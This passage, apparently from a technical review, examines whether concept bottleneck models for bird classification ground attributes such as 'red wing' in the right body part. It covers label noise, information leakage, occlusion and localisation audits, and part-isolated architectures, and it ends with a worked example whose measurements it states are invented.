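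Joint training gave the 19.9% error rate mentioned earlier, compared with 24.0% for independent and 24.3% for sequential training. All three models got about 97% of the attribute labels right. None of the training losses includes a term for location in the picture.

### One list of attributes per species

The attribute labels in CUB are noisy because a single online worker, not a birding expert, labelled each picture. Some workers called a species' belly red, while others chose "rufous", a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by majority vote. If more than half of the crow pictures have the label "black wing", every crow picture gets it. They then dropped the attributes that fewer than ten species had, which left 112 of the original 312.

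The vote also removes all variation within a species. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that it mislabels some birds, because parts can be hidden and birds of one species can differ by sex and age. If most cardinal pictures show red males, the brown females get the red labels too.

Identical labels also make a shortcut possible. Let *C*ₛⱼ be 1 if species *s* has attribute *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p*ₛ(*x*) be the probability that the network would give to species *s*. The network could then compute the attribute score as

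*g*ⱼ(*x*) = *C*₁ⱼ*p*₁(*x*) + *C*₂ⱼ*p*₂(*x*) + … + *C*₂₀₀ⱼ*p*₂₀₀(*x*)

If every image of a species has the same attribute labels, a network can predict the attributes from the species alone. A network that identified a bird as a cardinal with certainty would give "red wing" a score of 1, even if a branch hid the wing. Its scores would match all the labels whenever it identified the species correctly, and many of them when it mistook one species for a similar one. A real network could do this without explicitly calculating species probabilities, because any cue to the species also helps predict the attributes. An attribute accuracy of 97% therefore doesn't show whether a model bases each score on the relevant part or on the species.

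### Early evidence

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) drew heatmaps for individual attributes instead of species. The heatmaps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and all three heatmap methods missed the leg for "leg color". Joint and independent training gave similar results, so the species loss can't be the only cause. But the study shows only a few pictures, and the researchers warn that existing heatmap methods may not suit this kind of model.

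Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the heatmaps' locations on a larger scale. They drew a box of 90 by 90 pixels around the peak of each attribute's heatmap and counted how often it contained the labelled position of the part. For standard bottleneck models built on eight different networks, it did so between 11.7% and 26.2% of the time. The box covers 16% of a picture of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, so the lowest results are no better than placing the box at random would give.

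Removing the part is a more direct test, because it doesn't depend on a heatmap. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, edited the bill out of a bird photograph. Their model still confidently predicted a black bill, a bill shorter than the head and an "all-purpose" bill shape. It still made two of these three predictions when they removed the whole head. In a similar example from Huang and colleagues, removing the head lowered the predicted probability of a grey forehead only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

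These are single pictures, but Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, found the same pattern across CUB. They blacked out either the part an attribute describes or an unrelated part, and measured how much the attribute's score changed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average change was 0.113 for the right part and 0.107 for an unrelated one, and their model could still predict a tail's colour after they had covered the tail.

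### Attributes that occur together

Heidemann and colleagues explain such results by correlation between attributes. If birds with a blue forehead nearly always have a blue crown, a network can learn one of the two and use it for both. To test this, they compared the model's accuracy on pictures with both or neither attribute of a pair to its accuracy on pictures with only one. For strongly correlated pairs, the model was less accurate when only one attribute was present.

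They then generated pictures of three-dimensional shapes, which let them control the correlation. When a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) always appeared together in training, the network learned to recognise the torus. When the two shapes varied independently in new pictures, it was right about the torus 99.5% of the time but about the icosphere only 43.1%. An ordinary test set has the same correlations as the training set, so it would not reveal the problem.

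Giving more weight to training pictures with only one of the two shapes raised the accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94. This remedy needs pictures that show one attribute without the other. CUB labels attributes by species, so its labels can't provide such pictures for two attributes that always belong to the same species.

An experiment by Raman and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a bottleneck model on pictures in which each object was a triangle or a square, independently of the others. Covering the right object changed its score by 0.500, almost ten times the change of 0.052 from covering another object. In the bird model, the two changes were nearly the same.

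Independence was not enough for every design. A concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each attribute by a list of numbers as well as a score, reacted almost equally to both masks on the same pictures (0.380 and 0.355). The researchers could also reverse the ordinary model's scores with specially designed changes elsewhere in the picture, so it wasn't perfectly local either.

### Scores that carry too much information

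An attribute score can also reveal more about the species than its name suggests, which is called leakage. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) defines leakage about the class as

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

Here *Ĉ* is the model's representation of the attribute, *C* is the true label, *Y* is the class, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one variable from another. For example, the label "red wing" is the same for a cardinal and a summer tanager. If the model always gives cardinals a score of 0.95 and tanagers 0.85, the score distinguishes two species that the label does not.

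Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, also measured leakage between attributes, where the score for one attribute carries extra information about another. They found both kinds of leakage in CEMs.

Margeloiu and colleagues demonstrated leakage in models that grade arthritis from knee X-rays on a four-level scale. They trained models with only one attribute in the bottleneck, such as the width of the joint space. A predictor given the attribute's true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the attribute. Jointly trained models had an error of 0.44 to 0.50, so their single score must have contained information beyond the attribute. Independently trained models had about the same error as the predictor given the true value.

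Raman and colleagues point out that leakage and reliance on the wrong part are separate problems. A "red wing" score that depends on a red tail uses the wrong part, but it may reveal no more about the species than the label does. A score that depends only on the wing can still leak the species through the exact shade of red.

### What the CUB labels can support

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published the most thorough examination of both problems on CUB. They first compared the species-level labels with the workers' original labels for each picture. The two sets agree on about 82% of picture-attribute pairs. When the researchers kept only the labels that workers had marked as definite, about 55% of the total, agreement rose only to 84%.

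In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker marked an attribute as present but it is labelled absent for the species. This can happen when only a minority of a species' pictures show the attribute, or when the worker made a mistake. In the other cases, the attribute is typical of the species but the worker didn't mark it, often because the part was hidden or too small to see. Workers also sometimes labelled parts that were not in the picture, such as the tail in a close-up of a head.

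The standard models in the audit match about 95% of the species-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model following the visible evidence would match only about 82%, so any accuracy well above this must come from recognising the species. That conclusion is too strong, because some of the workers' disagreement with these labels is error that the majority vote corrects. A network that classifies a belly's attributes more accurately than the average worker could match the vote more often than the worker did.

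Another of their results shows how noisy the workers' labels are. A CEM trained on species-level labels predicted the workers' labels for new pictures slightly better than a CEM trained on the workers' labels did (81.2% against 79.8%). Even so, a picture doesn't show the colour of a hidden leg, so at least part of the 95% must come from other evidence.

In their audit, Saralajew and colleagues then tested how well the attributes alone can identify a species. They gave classifiers the workers' labels for each picture but not the picture itself. The best classifier, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas common bottleneck models exceed 70%. The researchers did not use the species-level labels, because each species has a unique list and a simple lookup would always give the right answer.

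Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as a reference value, not a ceiling. Better labels would probably support higher accuracy, and a yes-or-no label also discards detail that a network could legitimately use, such as how dark a red wing is. The gap between 37.5% and 70% shows that the models use information beyond the recorded attributes, but some of that information may be legitimate.

### How species information enters the scores

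A model may also use information that bypasses the displayed scores. To test this, Saralajew and colleagues trained a linear layer to predict the species from the scores alone, and compared its accuracy with the model's own. For a CEM trained on species-level labels, the layer reached 69.7% and the model 76.9%. With the workers' labels, the layer reached 52.2% and the model 67.5%, a larger gap. A layer that received the CEM's internal lists of numbers recovered nearly all of the missing accuracy. The CEM therefore bases part of its decision on information that users can't see in the scores.

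An ordinary bottleneck model has no such route, but its scores can still carry information about the species. Saralajew and colleagues tested this by limiting the area that each score could use. In a ResNet50, every position can receive information from most of the picture. They replaced it with a BagNet, a similar network in which each position depends only on a small square patch. Each attribute's score was its best match anywhere in the picture. They trained these models on the species-level attribute labels without a species loss, then measured how well a linear layer could identify the species from the scores.

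| Area available to each score | Attribute labels matched | Species identified from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Most of the drop, from 72% to 43%, comes with the first restriction, after which the scores still match 90% of the attribute labels. Such high agreement is easier to reach because absent attributes outnumber present ones by about nine to one on average, according to Koh and colleagues. Still, the local scores lose much more species information than attribute accuracy.

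Adding a species loss to the 33-pixel model had the opposite effect. The species accuracy recoverable from its attribute scores rose to 55.0%, while the share of attribute labels it matched fell to 70.6%. Joint training evidently makes the attribute scores better at predicting the species but less accurate for the attributes themselves.

The overall strength of the activations can carry information too. In a standard bottleneck model, 99.7% of the variation in the attribute scores came from the lengths of the activation and weight vectors, and almost none from the angle between them. One strong set of activations can therefore raise many attribute scores at once. When the researchers fixed both lengths, the share of species the model identified fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

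Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the 33-pixel scores carry roughly as much information about the species as the true attributes do. The two figures, 43% and 37.5%, are close, but the first comes from training on species-level labels and the second from the workers' labels. With the workers' labels, the 33-pixel model reached only 25.2%. The similarity also doesn't show that the model measures the named attributes, because two sets of scores can contain equal amounts of information about different things. The researchers add that changing the network may alter more than the patch size.

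### Where the scores peak

When each score comes from a single patch, its location is easy to check without a heatmap method. Saralajew and colleagues measured how often the centre of the best patch lay within about 34 pixels of the labelled part, in pictures 224 pixels wide. They included only attributes that the worker had seen and the model had correctly predicted. The table compares training on species-level labels with training on the workers' labels for each picture.

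| Part | Species-level labels | Labels for each picture |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the scores for body, wing and tail attributes mostly peak at the head. The head is a good clue to the species, and each species has a single list of attributes, so a patch of the head can predict all of them. Restricting the patch therefore doesn't ensure that the network uses the right one. The workers' labels weaken the shortcut through the head because they vary between pictures of the same species.

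A random point would lie within 34 pixels of a given part about 7% of the time, or less if the part is near the picture's edge. The results for tails and legs are therefore no better than chance with either kind of label, and tail scores trained on species-level labels seem to rest on the tail less often than chance. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that these parts are hard to locate because they are small and at the edge of the bird.

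The researchers also report that about 95% of the peaks fall within 112 pixels of the right part, and infer that the scores at least peak on the bird. This is plausible, since they cropped the pictures around the bird. But 112 pixels is half the width of the picture, so many points in the background would also fall within that distance.

Ramachandram found a similar preference for the head in a model with separate attention maps for 12 body parts. Without training on part positions, only 8.0% of the maps pointed to the right place. In the example picture, the maps for the bill and the eye were close to their targets even without this training, probably because the head stands out. A high location score for a bill attribute is therefore weaker evidence that the model relies on the right part than the same score for a wing attribute.

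### What happens when the part is covered

Saralajew and colleagues also blurred parts of the bird and measured how far its attribute scores fell. They compared the 33-pixel model with a CEM, both trained on species-level labels. The first row of the table gives their results for blurring the part that the attribute describes, and the other two rows are derived from the differences they report.

| Blurred area | Fall in the 33-pixel model's score (scale −1 to 1) | Fall in the CEM's score (scale 0 to 1) |
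|---|---|---|
| The attribute's own part | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| An unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| A random area | 0.082 | 0.017 |

Losing the right part clearly affects the 33-pixel model, but losing an unrelated part has about two thirds as much effect. This fits the preference for the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head attributes by 0.755 on average, while blurring another part lowered the scores for that part's attributes by 0.135.

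The CEM's scores hardly changed, whether or not the blur covered the right part. Yet blurring the right part changed the CEM's choice of species in 19.4% of cases. A user could not tell from the displayed scores why the answer had changed.

Part of this insensitivity could come from the scale, because the CEM's scores are probabilities, which change very little near 0 and 1. If the raw score behind a probability fell from 6 to 4, the probability would fall only from 0.998 to 0.982. The researchers avoid comparing the two scales directly by comparing the effects of different blurs within each model, but measuring the CEM's raw scores would be a more sensitive test.

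### Colour attributes and shape attributes

The audit groups its location and occlusion results by part, not by factor, so we can't tell from them whether "red wing" is better grounded than "rounded wing". The available evidence suggests that colour and shape attributes have different weaknesses.

Workers' labels agree with the species-level labels more often for overall colour and size than for fine details of shape or for tail attributes, mainly because the details are harder to see. Colour can also be recognised from a smaller part of the picture. A 9 by 9 pixel patch can show that a bill is red, but it is usually too small to show that it is curved. Saralajew and colleagues give this as a reason why the smallest patches match fewer attribute labels, although they don't report the accuracy for each factor.

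Colours are especially easy to read off the wrong part. The five most strongly correlated pairs of attributes that Heidemann and colleagues found in CUB all involve colours, such as yellow breast and yellow belly. Shape attributes have less obvious substitutes. For example, medium-sized birds less often have a bill shorter than the head, so a network can estimate bill length partly from body size.

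One of the audit's tests uses pairs of attributes with the same description at different parts, such as a white throat and a white belly, so it applies mainly to colours and patterns. It measures how often an attribute's score peaks closer to its own part than to the other one. This happened in 51.9% of cases with species-level labels and 56.9% with the workers' labels; chance would give 50%. The model may have found a white area, but it hardly distinguished which part was white.

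Covering a wing removes its colour, pattern and shape together, as greying out a region does in MorphoSHAP, so an occlusion test can't show which of them the score for "red wing" depends on. Changing only one of them would show whether the score depends on that one.

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) made such changes with an image generator. The dataset contains 38,400 artificial pictures of 33 CUB species, each with one altered colour, shape or pattern. To make a blue jay with a yellow crown, the generator produces a blue jay alongside a bird that naturally has a yellow crown, and keeps the two pictures similar during the early steps. An automatic check and human reviewers then removed pictures where the change had failed or the rest of the bird had altered too much.

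When Bader and colleagues showed a bottleneck model the blue jay with a yellow crown, it predicted exactly the attributes of an ordinary blue jay, including a blue crown, as the lookup formula would. Models trained on the workers' labels for each picture could not reliably detect the changed attributes either, so replacing the species-level labels doesn't solve the problem by itself. The pictures are artificial and show combinations that the models never saw in training, which makes the test harder than one with ordinary photographs. But a score that measured the colour of the crown should not depend on the rest of the bird.

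### When leakage is useful

Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage because no list of attributes describes everything that distinguishes 200 species, so a model that uses only the listed attributes loses accuracy. With 22 CUB attributes, an independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 unlabelled activations alongside the attributes identified 73.3%, and it predicted the attributes almost as well as the bottleneck did.

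Such a model can rely on the 500 other numbers instead of its attributes, so correcting a wrong attribute has little effect. Espinosa Zarlenga prevents this with an additional loss. During training, the model must also predict the species after the true attribute values have replaced its own scores. This trains the model to use the attributes where they help and the other numbers for information the attributes lack.

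After this training, corrections improved the predictions again. On average, 4.31 of the five largest weights for each species were also among the five largest in the bottleneck without extra activations. This overlap was 4.45 between two such bottlenecks trained from different starting points, but only 2.01 for the model with extra activations and no additional loss.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the attributes miss and stays separate from the part of the representation that a correction changes. Saralajew and colleagues accept that such leakage can be useful, but want to know where the additional accuracy comes from before anyone credits it to the attributes. The two positions are compatible, because a model can predict attributes accurately and respond well to corrections while taking its evidence for a wing attribute from the head. Espinosa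 Zarlenga's criteria for benign leakage don't test where the attribute scores get their evidence.

Corrections on CUB are also a poor test of this. In the original experiments, Koh and colleagues took the corrected values from the species-level labels, except that they set the attributes of hidden parts to zero. Each correction therefore told the model what is typical of the species, which may differ from what the photograph shows. A real user would look at the bill and correct the "curved bill" score to match it. If the model has learned to treat that score as a general sign of the species, the correction could have an unexpected effect. Saralajew and colleagues raised this concern but did not test it.

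The cardinal's table depends on where the extra information is. If it is in separate activations, we can report their total contribution as unexplained evidence next to the named attributes. If it is inside the score for "red wing", it will be counted as evidence from the wing's colour, and no later calculation on the scores can remove it. Newer models such as the one in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) therefore also train on the region of the picture that should support each attribute.

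## Restricting an attribute to its own part

The mildest way to tie an attribute to its part is to add a training loss that favours the right location, because this leaves the network's connections unchanged. The Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model (2025) and SL-CBM (2026) both use such a loss. Stricter methods fix in advance which part each attribute is predicted from, or compute each part's features without using the rest of the picture.

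### Losses that reward the right location

Ramachandram describes three related models. VLG-CBM ties each attribute to a box from an object detector, DCBM uses regions from a segmentation program, and DOT-CBM learns how strongly to match each image patch with each attribute. DOT-CBM identified 85.4% of the birds in CUB, but any of its attributes can in principle use any patch. A location loss has a similar weakness, because it penalizes evidence from the wrong place but the network can still use that evidence if the benefit outweighs the penalty.

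Ramachandram's own model shows how much a location loss can achieve, because it could be trained with and without one. The model has an attention map for each of 12 body parts, a set of weights over the picture that add up to one. The loss penalises the distance between the map's centre and the part's labelled position. In the test, a map counts as correct if its strongest patch lies within one patch of the labelled position. A patch is 16 pixels wide in a 512-by-512 picture, so this test is much stricter than that of Saralajew and colleagues, who allowed a margin of 34 pixels in a 224-pixel picture.

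| Training pictures with part positions | Correct maps | Species identified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 54 | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| 539 | 67.0% | 88.8% |
| 5,394 | 70.4% | 88.9% |

Part positions in only 27 pictures are enough to make more than half of the maps correct, so this kind of grounding needs little labelling. According to the abstract, species accuracy without any positions is within a point of the fully supervised model's, but the reported figures differ by about 2.5 points. The difference is still small compared with the change in the maps' location, so species accuracy is almost no help in judging whether the maps are in the right place.

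### A fixed table of attributes and parts

The location loss is one component of the model, but the main idea is a table, fixed before training, that assigns each attribute to one part. The model's input comes from DINOv3, a large vision transformer trained on unlabelled pictures and kept fixed while the model trains. DINOv3 turns a photograph into a 32 by 32 grid with 768 activations at each position.

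A small network called the foreground gate then gives each position *n* a value *g*ₙ between 0 and 1, which estimates whether the position is on the bird. Ramachandram trained the gate either with labelled boxes around the birds or with rough foreground maps derived from DINOv3's features. The rough maps gave more accurate part locations (70.4% correct, against 52.2% with the boxes), probably because the boxes also contain a lot of background.

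Next, the model looks for the parts. Each part *p* has a learned query, a list of numbers that the model compares with the activations at every position. The result is a score for each position:

score = match(*p*, *n*) + log *g*ₙ − (distance from *n* to *μ*ₚ)² / (2*σ*ₚ²)

Here *μ*ₚ is the expected position of the part, which starts at its average position in labelled pictures, and *σ*ₚ sets how far the part may be from there. Adding log *g*ₙ has the same effect as multiplying the position's weight by *g*ₙ before the weights are scaled to add up to one. A gate value of 0.01 therefore makes a background position count a hundred times less. The scaled weights *a*ₚₙ form the attention map, and the part's feature vector is a weighted average of the features *v*ₙ:

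*T*ₚ = *a*ₚ₁*v*₁ + *a*ₚ₂*v*₂ + …

The fixed table now connects these vectors to the attributes. Each attribute that belongs to a part receives only the vector of that part. The attributes for overall size and shape use a separate vector, which averages over the whole bird and has no expected position. For a wing attribute *j*, the raw score is

*z*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ · *T*(wing) + *b*ⱼ

The model converts *z*ⱼ into a probability, and a linear layer adds up the weighted probabilities to get the score of each species.

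The score for "red wing" can't depend on the bill's feature vector. Suppose the wing vector is (0.2, 0.8), the bill vector is (0.9, 0.1), the weights for "red wing" are (1, 2), and *b*ⱼ = 0. The raw score is 0.2 + 1.6 = 1.8, and it stays at 1.8 for any bill vector because the formula doesn't include that vector. Training can't change this, since the table has no learnable parameters.

The table also makes some errors easier to trace. In a photograph of a Tennessee warbler, the model gave several wrong attributes a probability of at least 97%, even though the attention maps were on the right parts. A user can therefore rule out a misplaced map as the cause.

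However, the table doesn't limit how much a score reveals about the species. Ramachandram compared the usual joint training with training the species layer on frozen attribute scores. Freezing the scores reduced species accuracy from 89.0% to 77.1% but made the attribute probabilities much more accurate, with the average calibration error falling from 0.22 to 0.02. Randomly corrupting half of the attributes removed nearly all of the frozen-score version's accuracy but hardly affected the joint version. The joint model evidently stores extra information about the species in the exact values of its scores, so part of its accuracy comes from this leakage.

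### What a part's features contain

A more serious problem is that the wing vector may contain information about the bill. In each layer of a vision transformer, every patch updates its features with a weighted mixture of the features of all patches, a step called self-attention. DINOv3 applies self-attention many times before the part queries receive any features.

Suppose redness is a single number, 0 at the brown wing and 1 at the red bill, and one layer replaces the wing's value with 70% of its own value plus 30% of the bill's. The wing position now has a redness of 0.3. If someone recoloured the bill brown, that value would fall to 0, even though the wing had not changed. The table would still connect "red wing" only to the wing vector, and the attention map would still be on the wing, but the score would fall because of the bill.

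Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured how common this is. Metonymy is the figure of speech in which one thing stands for another related to it, as a part's features here come to stand for the whole object. For each part, they trained a linear classifier to predict the attributes of all parts from that part's features. The specificity of the wing features, for example, is

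(accuracy on wing attributes from wing features) − (accuracy on wing attributes from other parts' features)

The accuracy measure is average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1. A specificity near zero means the head predicts the wing's attributes about as well as the wing does.

A bird's head colour often predicts its wing colour, so low specificity doesn't prove that the network mixed information between parts. Aniraj and colleagues therefore computed the features in two ways. In late masking, the network processes the whole picture and they average the features inside the part afterwards, much as the part queries do. In early masking, they block attention between parts in every layer, so the features can depend only on the part's own patches. True correlations between attributes affect both versions, so the difference between them comes mainly from mixing.

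| Network | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE, trained to fill in hidden patches | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Early masking gave a higher specificity in every case. Aniraj and colleagues describe the increase on birds as roughly threefold, which is generous because the increase ranges from 1.2 times for MAE to 3.7 times for DINOv3. The effect on faces is much larger, probably because attributes such as wearing a hat and smiling are largely unrelated. Networks trained to keep their features local did only slightly better on birds, with a specificity of at most 0.047 under late masking.

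These results matter for the part-factorised model, which uses the same size of DINOv3 and combines its features after the mixing. Of the networks tested both ways, DINOv3 gained the most on birds from early masking. Nobody has measured the specificity of Ramachandram's trained part vectors. Different attention weights could give a somewhat different value, but they can't undo the mixing because they are applied to features that are already mixed.

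Mixing may also explain why so few maps were correct without the location loss. The expected positions keep the queries apart but, as Ramachandram found, don't place them on the right parts. The table should help place them, because it ties each query to particular attributes. If the model could predict wing attributes only from features at the wing, training on them should pull the wing query towards the wing. That pull is weak when the features at every position describe most of the bird.

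### Computing each part separately

The solution is to divide the image into parts before the network can mix information between them. Aniraj and colleagues built a two-stage model that first finds the parts, then runs each one through a transformer with attention between parts blocked. On birds, this raised specificity from 0.035 to 0.056. The parts' agreement with the labelled positions also rose from 50 to 74, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Because each part is processed without information from the others, it must cover the whole area that its attributes depend on, so training favours a first stage that finds complete parts.

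The mask has to block weakly assigned patches completely, unlike a soft mask, which lets them contribute a little. On chest X-rays, a model could detect a disease from a drainage tube instead of the affected tissue. The most predictive part overlapped the area marked by radiologists 28% of the time with soft masks, and 76% of the time with strict masks that still passed a soft training signal back to the first stage.

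This model doesn't use a fixed table, so each attribute can draw on whichever part gives it the highest score. The head alone can still predict the wing's colour if head and wing colours usually go together. Grounding "red wing" therefore requires that the score use only the wing vector and that the wing vector come only from the wing. The part-factorised model meets the first condition and the two-stage model meets the second.

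Tomczyk and colleagues apply isolation to the choice of species. Their model, IsoPartFormer, separates the bird from the background and divides it into six parts without using part labels. Each part passes through the transformer alone, and the model shifts its position to the centre of the grid. The model also computes a term for each of the 15 pairs of parts, using only the two parts in the pair. Every species has a learned prototype for each part and each pair. If *f*ₖ is the feature vector of part *k* and *P*ₖ is the species' prototype for it, the part contributes

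*z*ₖ = *s* × *u*ₖ × (cos(*f*ₖ, *P*ₖ) − 1)

Here *u*ₖ is the part's share of the bird's area and *s* is a learned constant. A perfect match contributes 0, and a weaker match lowers the species' score. Suppose *s* is 10 and the head covers a fifth of the bird. With a cosine of 0.90, the head contributes −0.2 to the "cardinal" score. If its average contribution to the scores of the three closest rivals is −0.9, the explanation attributes 0.7 points of the cardinal's lead to the head.

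To check the effect of isolation, the researchers also trained the same model with full attention. When they removed all the other parts from the picture, on average 20.4% of a part's evidence changed with full attention and none changed with isolation. When they replaced the part itself with a uniform colour, the full-attention model kept 86.0% of the part's evidence and the isolated model kept 5.9%. That 5.9% comes from the uniform colour, which the model still processes as if it were the part.

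### Outlines without contents

The outline of an isolated part could carry information about the species even if its pixels didn't, because the program that divides the bird into parts uses the whole picture. Tomczyk and colleagues tested this on 2,000 bird photographs by filling every part with the same colour and keeping the original division. The isolated model identified 0.7% of the birds, close to the 0.5% expected from guessing, while the full-attention model identified 37.5%.

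The isolated result convincingly closes the loophole, and filling the parts with noise instead gave nearly the same figure (0.5%). The 37.5% is harder to interpret because that model could still use both the background and the bird's silhouette.

In an ordinary photograph, the isolated model still receives some information about shape, such as the curve of a bill against the sky, because its parts consist of whole patches and usually include a thin margin around the bird. The test therefore doesn't show that the model ignores shape. The model receives little information about how the parts are arranged, since it centres each part before processing it and forms the pairs from these centred parts. In a table of factors, its evidence from shape would therefore come mainly from within parts, and the row for a part can't contain much evidence from the layout of the whole bird.

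### Swapping parts between birds

If each term depends only on its own part, a user should be able to predict what happens when one part changes. Tomczyk and colleagues tested this by replacing one part of a correctly classified bird with the same part of a bird from the second-choice species. They then exchanged only that part's term in the original explanation and checked whether the new total predicted the model's decision. The comparison covers 1,040 swaps and uses only the terms for single parts.

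| | Isolated | Full attention |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation predicts the decision | 100% | 84.4% |
| Explanation identifies the part with the largest effect | 100% | 58.1% |
| Swapped part favours the new species | 64.7% | 11.3% |
| Swapped part still favours the original species | 3.1% | 86.3% |
| Model chooses the new species | 17.2% | 5.7% |

The 100% follows from the design, because no other term can change, so it confirms that the software works as intended. The 84.4% is also less impressive than it looks, because the full-attention model switched to the new species in only 5.7% of swaps, and always predicting "no change" could have been correct in up to 94% of them. Identifying the most important part is a better test, and the full-attention explanation was right in little more than half of those cases.

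In the full-attention model, a swapped part usually still counted as evidence for the original species, because information from the rest of the bird had overwritten the part's own. In the isolated model, a Brewer's blackbird given the wing of a red-winged blackbird, with its red shoulder patch, was classified as a red-winged blackbird. The swap changed the wing's texture and shape as well as its colour, so the red patch may not have been decisive. Swapping parts tests the parts in the rows of the cardinal's table, but not the attributes in its columns.

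### The cost of isolation and the limits of the guarantee

The table shows the percentage of test pictures that each version classified correctly, with a large and a smaller transformer.

| Version | Birds | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, full attention | 92.6 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Large, isolated | 91.9 | 91.5 | 93.3 |
| Smaller, full attention | 92.2 | 93.5 | 94.7 |
| Smaller, isolated | 90.7 | 90.3 | 92.8 |

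Isolation therefore lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points. ProtoPNet lost 40 points when the same researchers isolated its regions without retraining, so a network can do well with isolated parts if it is trained on them from the start. The complete system also needs about 3.5 times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the same large transformer, mostly to find the bird and its parts.

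Tomczyk and colleagues make clear that the guarantee holds only for a given division into parts. Editing the picture and dividing it again can move the parts. In one test, the researchers replaced the background with that of another photograph. The isolated model's decisions stayed the same with the original division, but 21.5% of them changed when the program divided the new picture again, slightly more than with full attention (18.5%). The correlation between a part's claimed contribution and the effect of removing it also fell, from 0.93 to 0.62, when the program found the parts again after each removal.

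The model also has no named attributes, and its six parts are too coarse for some rows of the cardinal's table. In the blackbird example, the researchers needed a ten-part version to separate the wing from the body. A natural next step would be to combine isolated parts with Ramachandram's table of attributes, using part labels or a location loss to ensure that the part called "wing" is the wing.

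### One code for the part and another for its kind

Even then, someone would have to list the attributes in advance. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) learns a description of parts and their variations without any labels. It starts from the features of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and describes each picture with two kinds of code.

The part code records which parts are present and where. DisParQ has a bank of 1,024 learned part types, such as a beak or a car wheel, and selects 16 of them for each picture. Each position on a 32 by 32 grid belongs to exactly one of the 16.

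The kind code says how this particular beak or wheel differs from the typical one. DisParQ averages the features *z* over the part's region and subtracts the stored vector *w* for that part type, after scaling both to length 1:

*r* = *z*/‖*z*‖ − *w*/‖*w*‖

If the vector for a typical wing is (0.8, 0.6) and the vector for the wing in the picture is (0.6, 0.8), the difference is (−0.2, 0.2). The real vectors have 768 numbers. DisParQ transforms the difference, splits the result into 16 groups of 48 numbers, and replaces each group with one of 64 stored patterns. A list of 16 pattern numbers then represents the kind of wing.

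A decoder must reconstruct DINOv2's summary of the whole picture from these codes alone, so the codes have to retain most of the information in that summary. A linear classifier identified 89.4% of CUB birds from the reconstruction, compared with 90.4% from DINOv2 itself. On a set of animals and vehicles with labelled parts, removing the kind code from a slightly simpler version lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The kind code therefore carries information that the names and positions of the parts don't.

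The part code can supply the row in a factor-based explanation, but the kind code can't supply the attribute because it doesn't separate colour from shape. All of a part's visual properties enter the same average and difference vector. Training chooses the 16 groups only for how well they help the decoder, and nothing ties one group to colour and another to shape. A red, rounded wing could change the same groups as a brown, pointed one.

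The part code also contains some shape information, because its position map records each part's outline. So evidence from a wing's shape may be in either code or both.

The examples suggest that the kind code mainly records what sort of object the part belongs to. In one map of beaks, the four closest to an evening grosbeak's beak all belonged to other evening grosbeaks. This species has an unusually thick, pale bill, so the match could be due to colour, shape or both. It could also be due to information from elsewhere in the picture, which DINOv2 mixes in as DINOv3 does. Pardyl and colleagues acknowledge that features from outside a region can enter its code, and that part of the grouping by species comes from DINOv2.

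The two codes are not fully independent either. When Pardyl and colleagues searched for matching parts in other pictures using the kind code alone, the closest match was the right part 78.9% of the time, almost as often as with the part code (79.7%). This conflicts with their statement that the kind code carries no information about which part it describes. The kind code may reveal the part because every part type has its own set of 64 patterns per group.

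A hue shift like the one Nauta and colleagues used could show whether any of the 16 groups specialise in colour. If shifting a wing's hue changed the pattern numbers of only a few groups, and bending its outline changed those of others, those groups could serve as separate columns for colour and shape. If both changes affected the same groups, the kind code would have to stay in a single column.

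## Testing a factor-based explanation against the network

We can test a factor map, whichever method produced it, by changing one property of the bird and running the network again. If the red head supplied 2.4 of the cardinal's 10 points, the same bird with a brown head should score about 7.6, provided that brown counts neither for nor against the species and that the factors' effects are additive.

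### Predicting the effect of a change

The researcher chooses a part, a factor and a replacement value, such as brown for the red of the head. They use the map to predict how far the raw score will fall, write the prediction down, edit the photograph so that only this property changes, and measure the actual fall. The prediction has to come first because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. The predictions below come from the cardinal's table, and the measurements are invented.

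| Change | Predicted fall | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|
| Head from red to brown | 2.4 | 2.1 |
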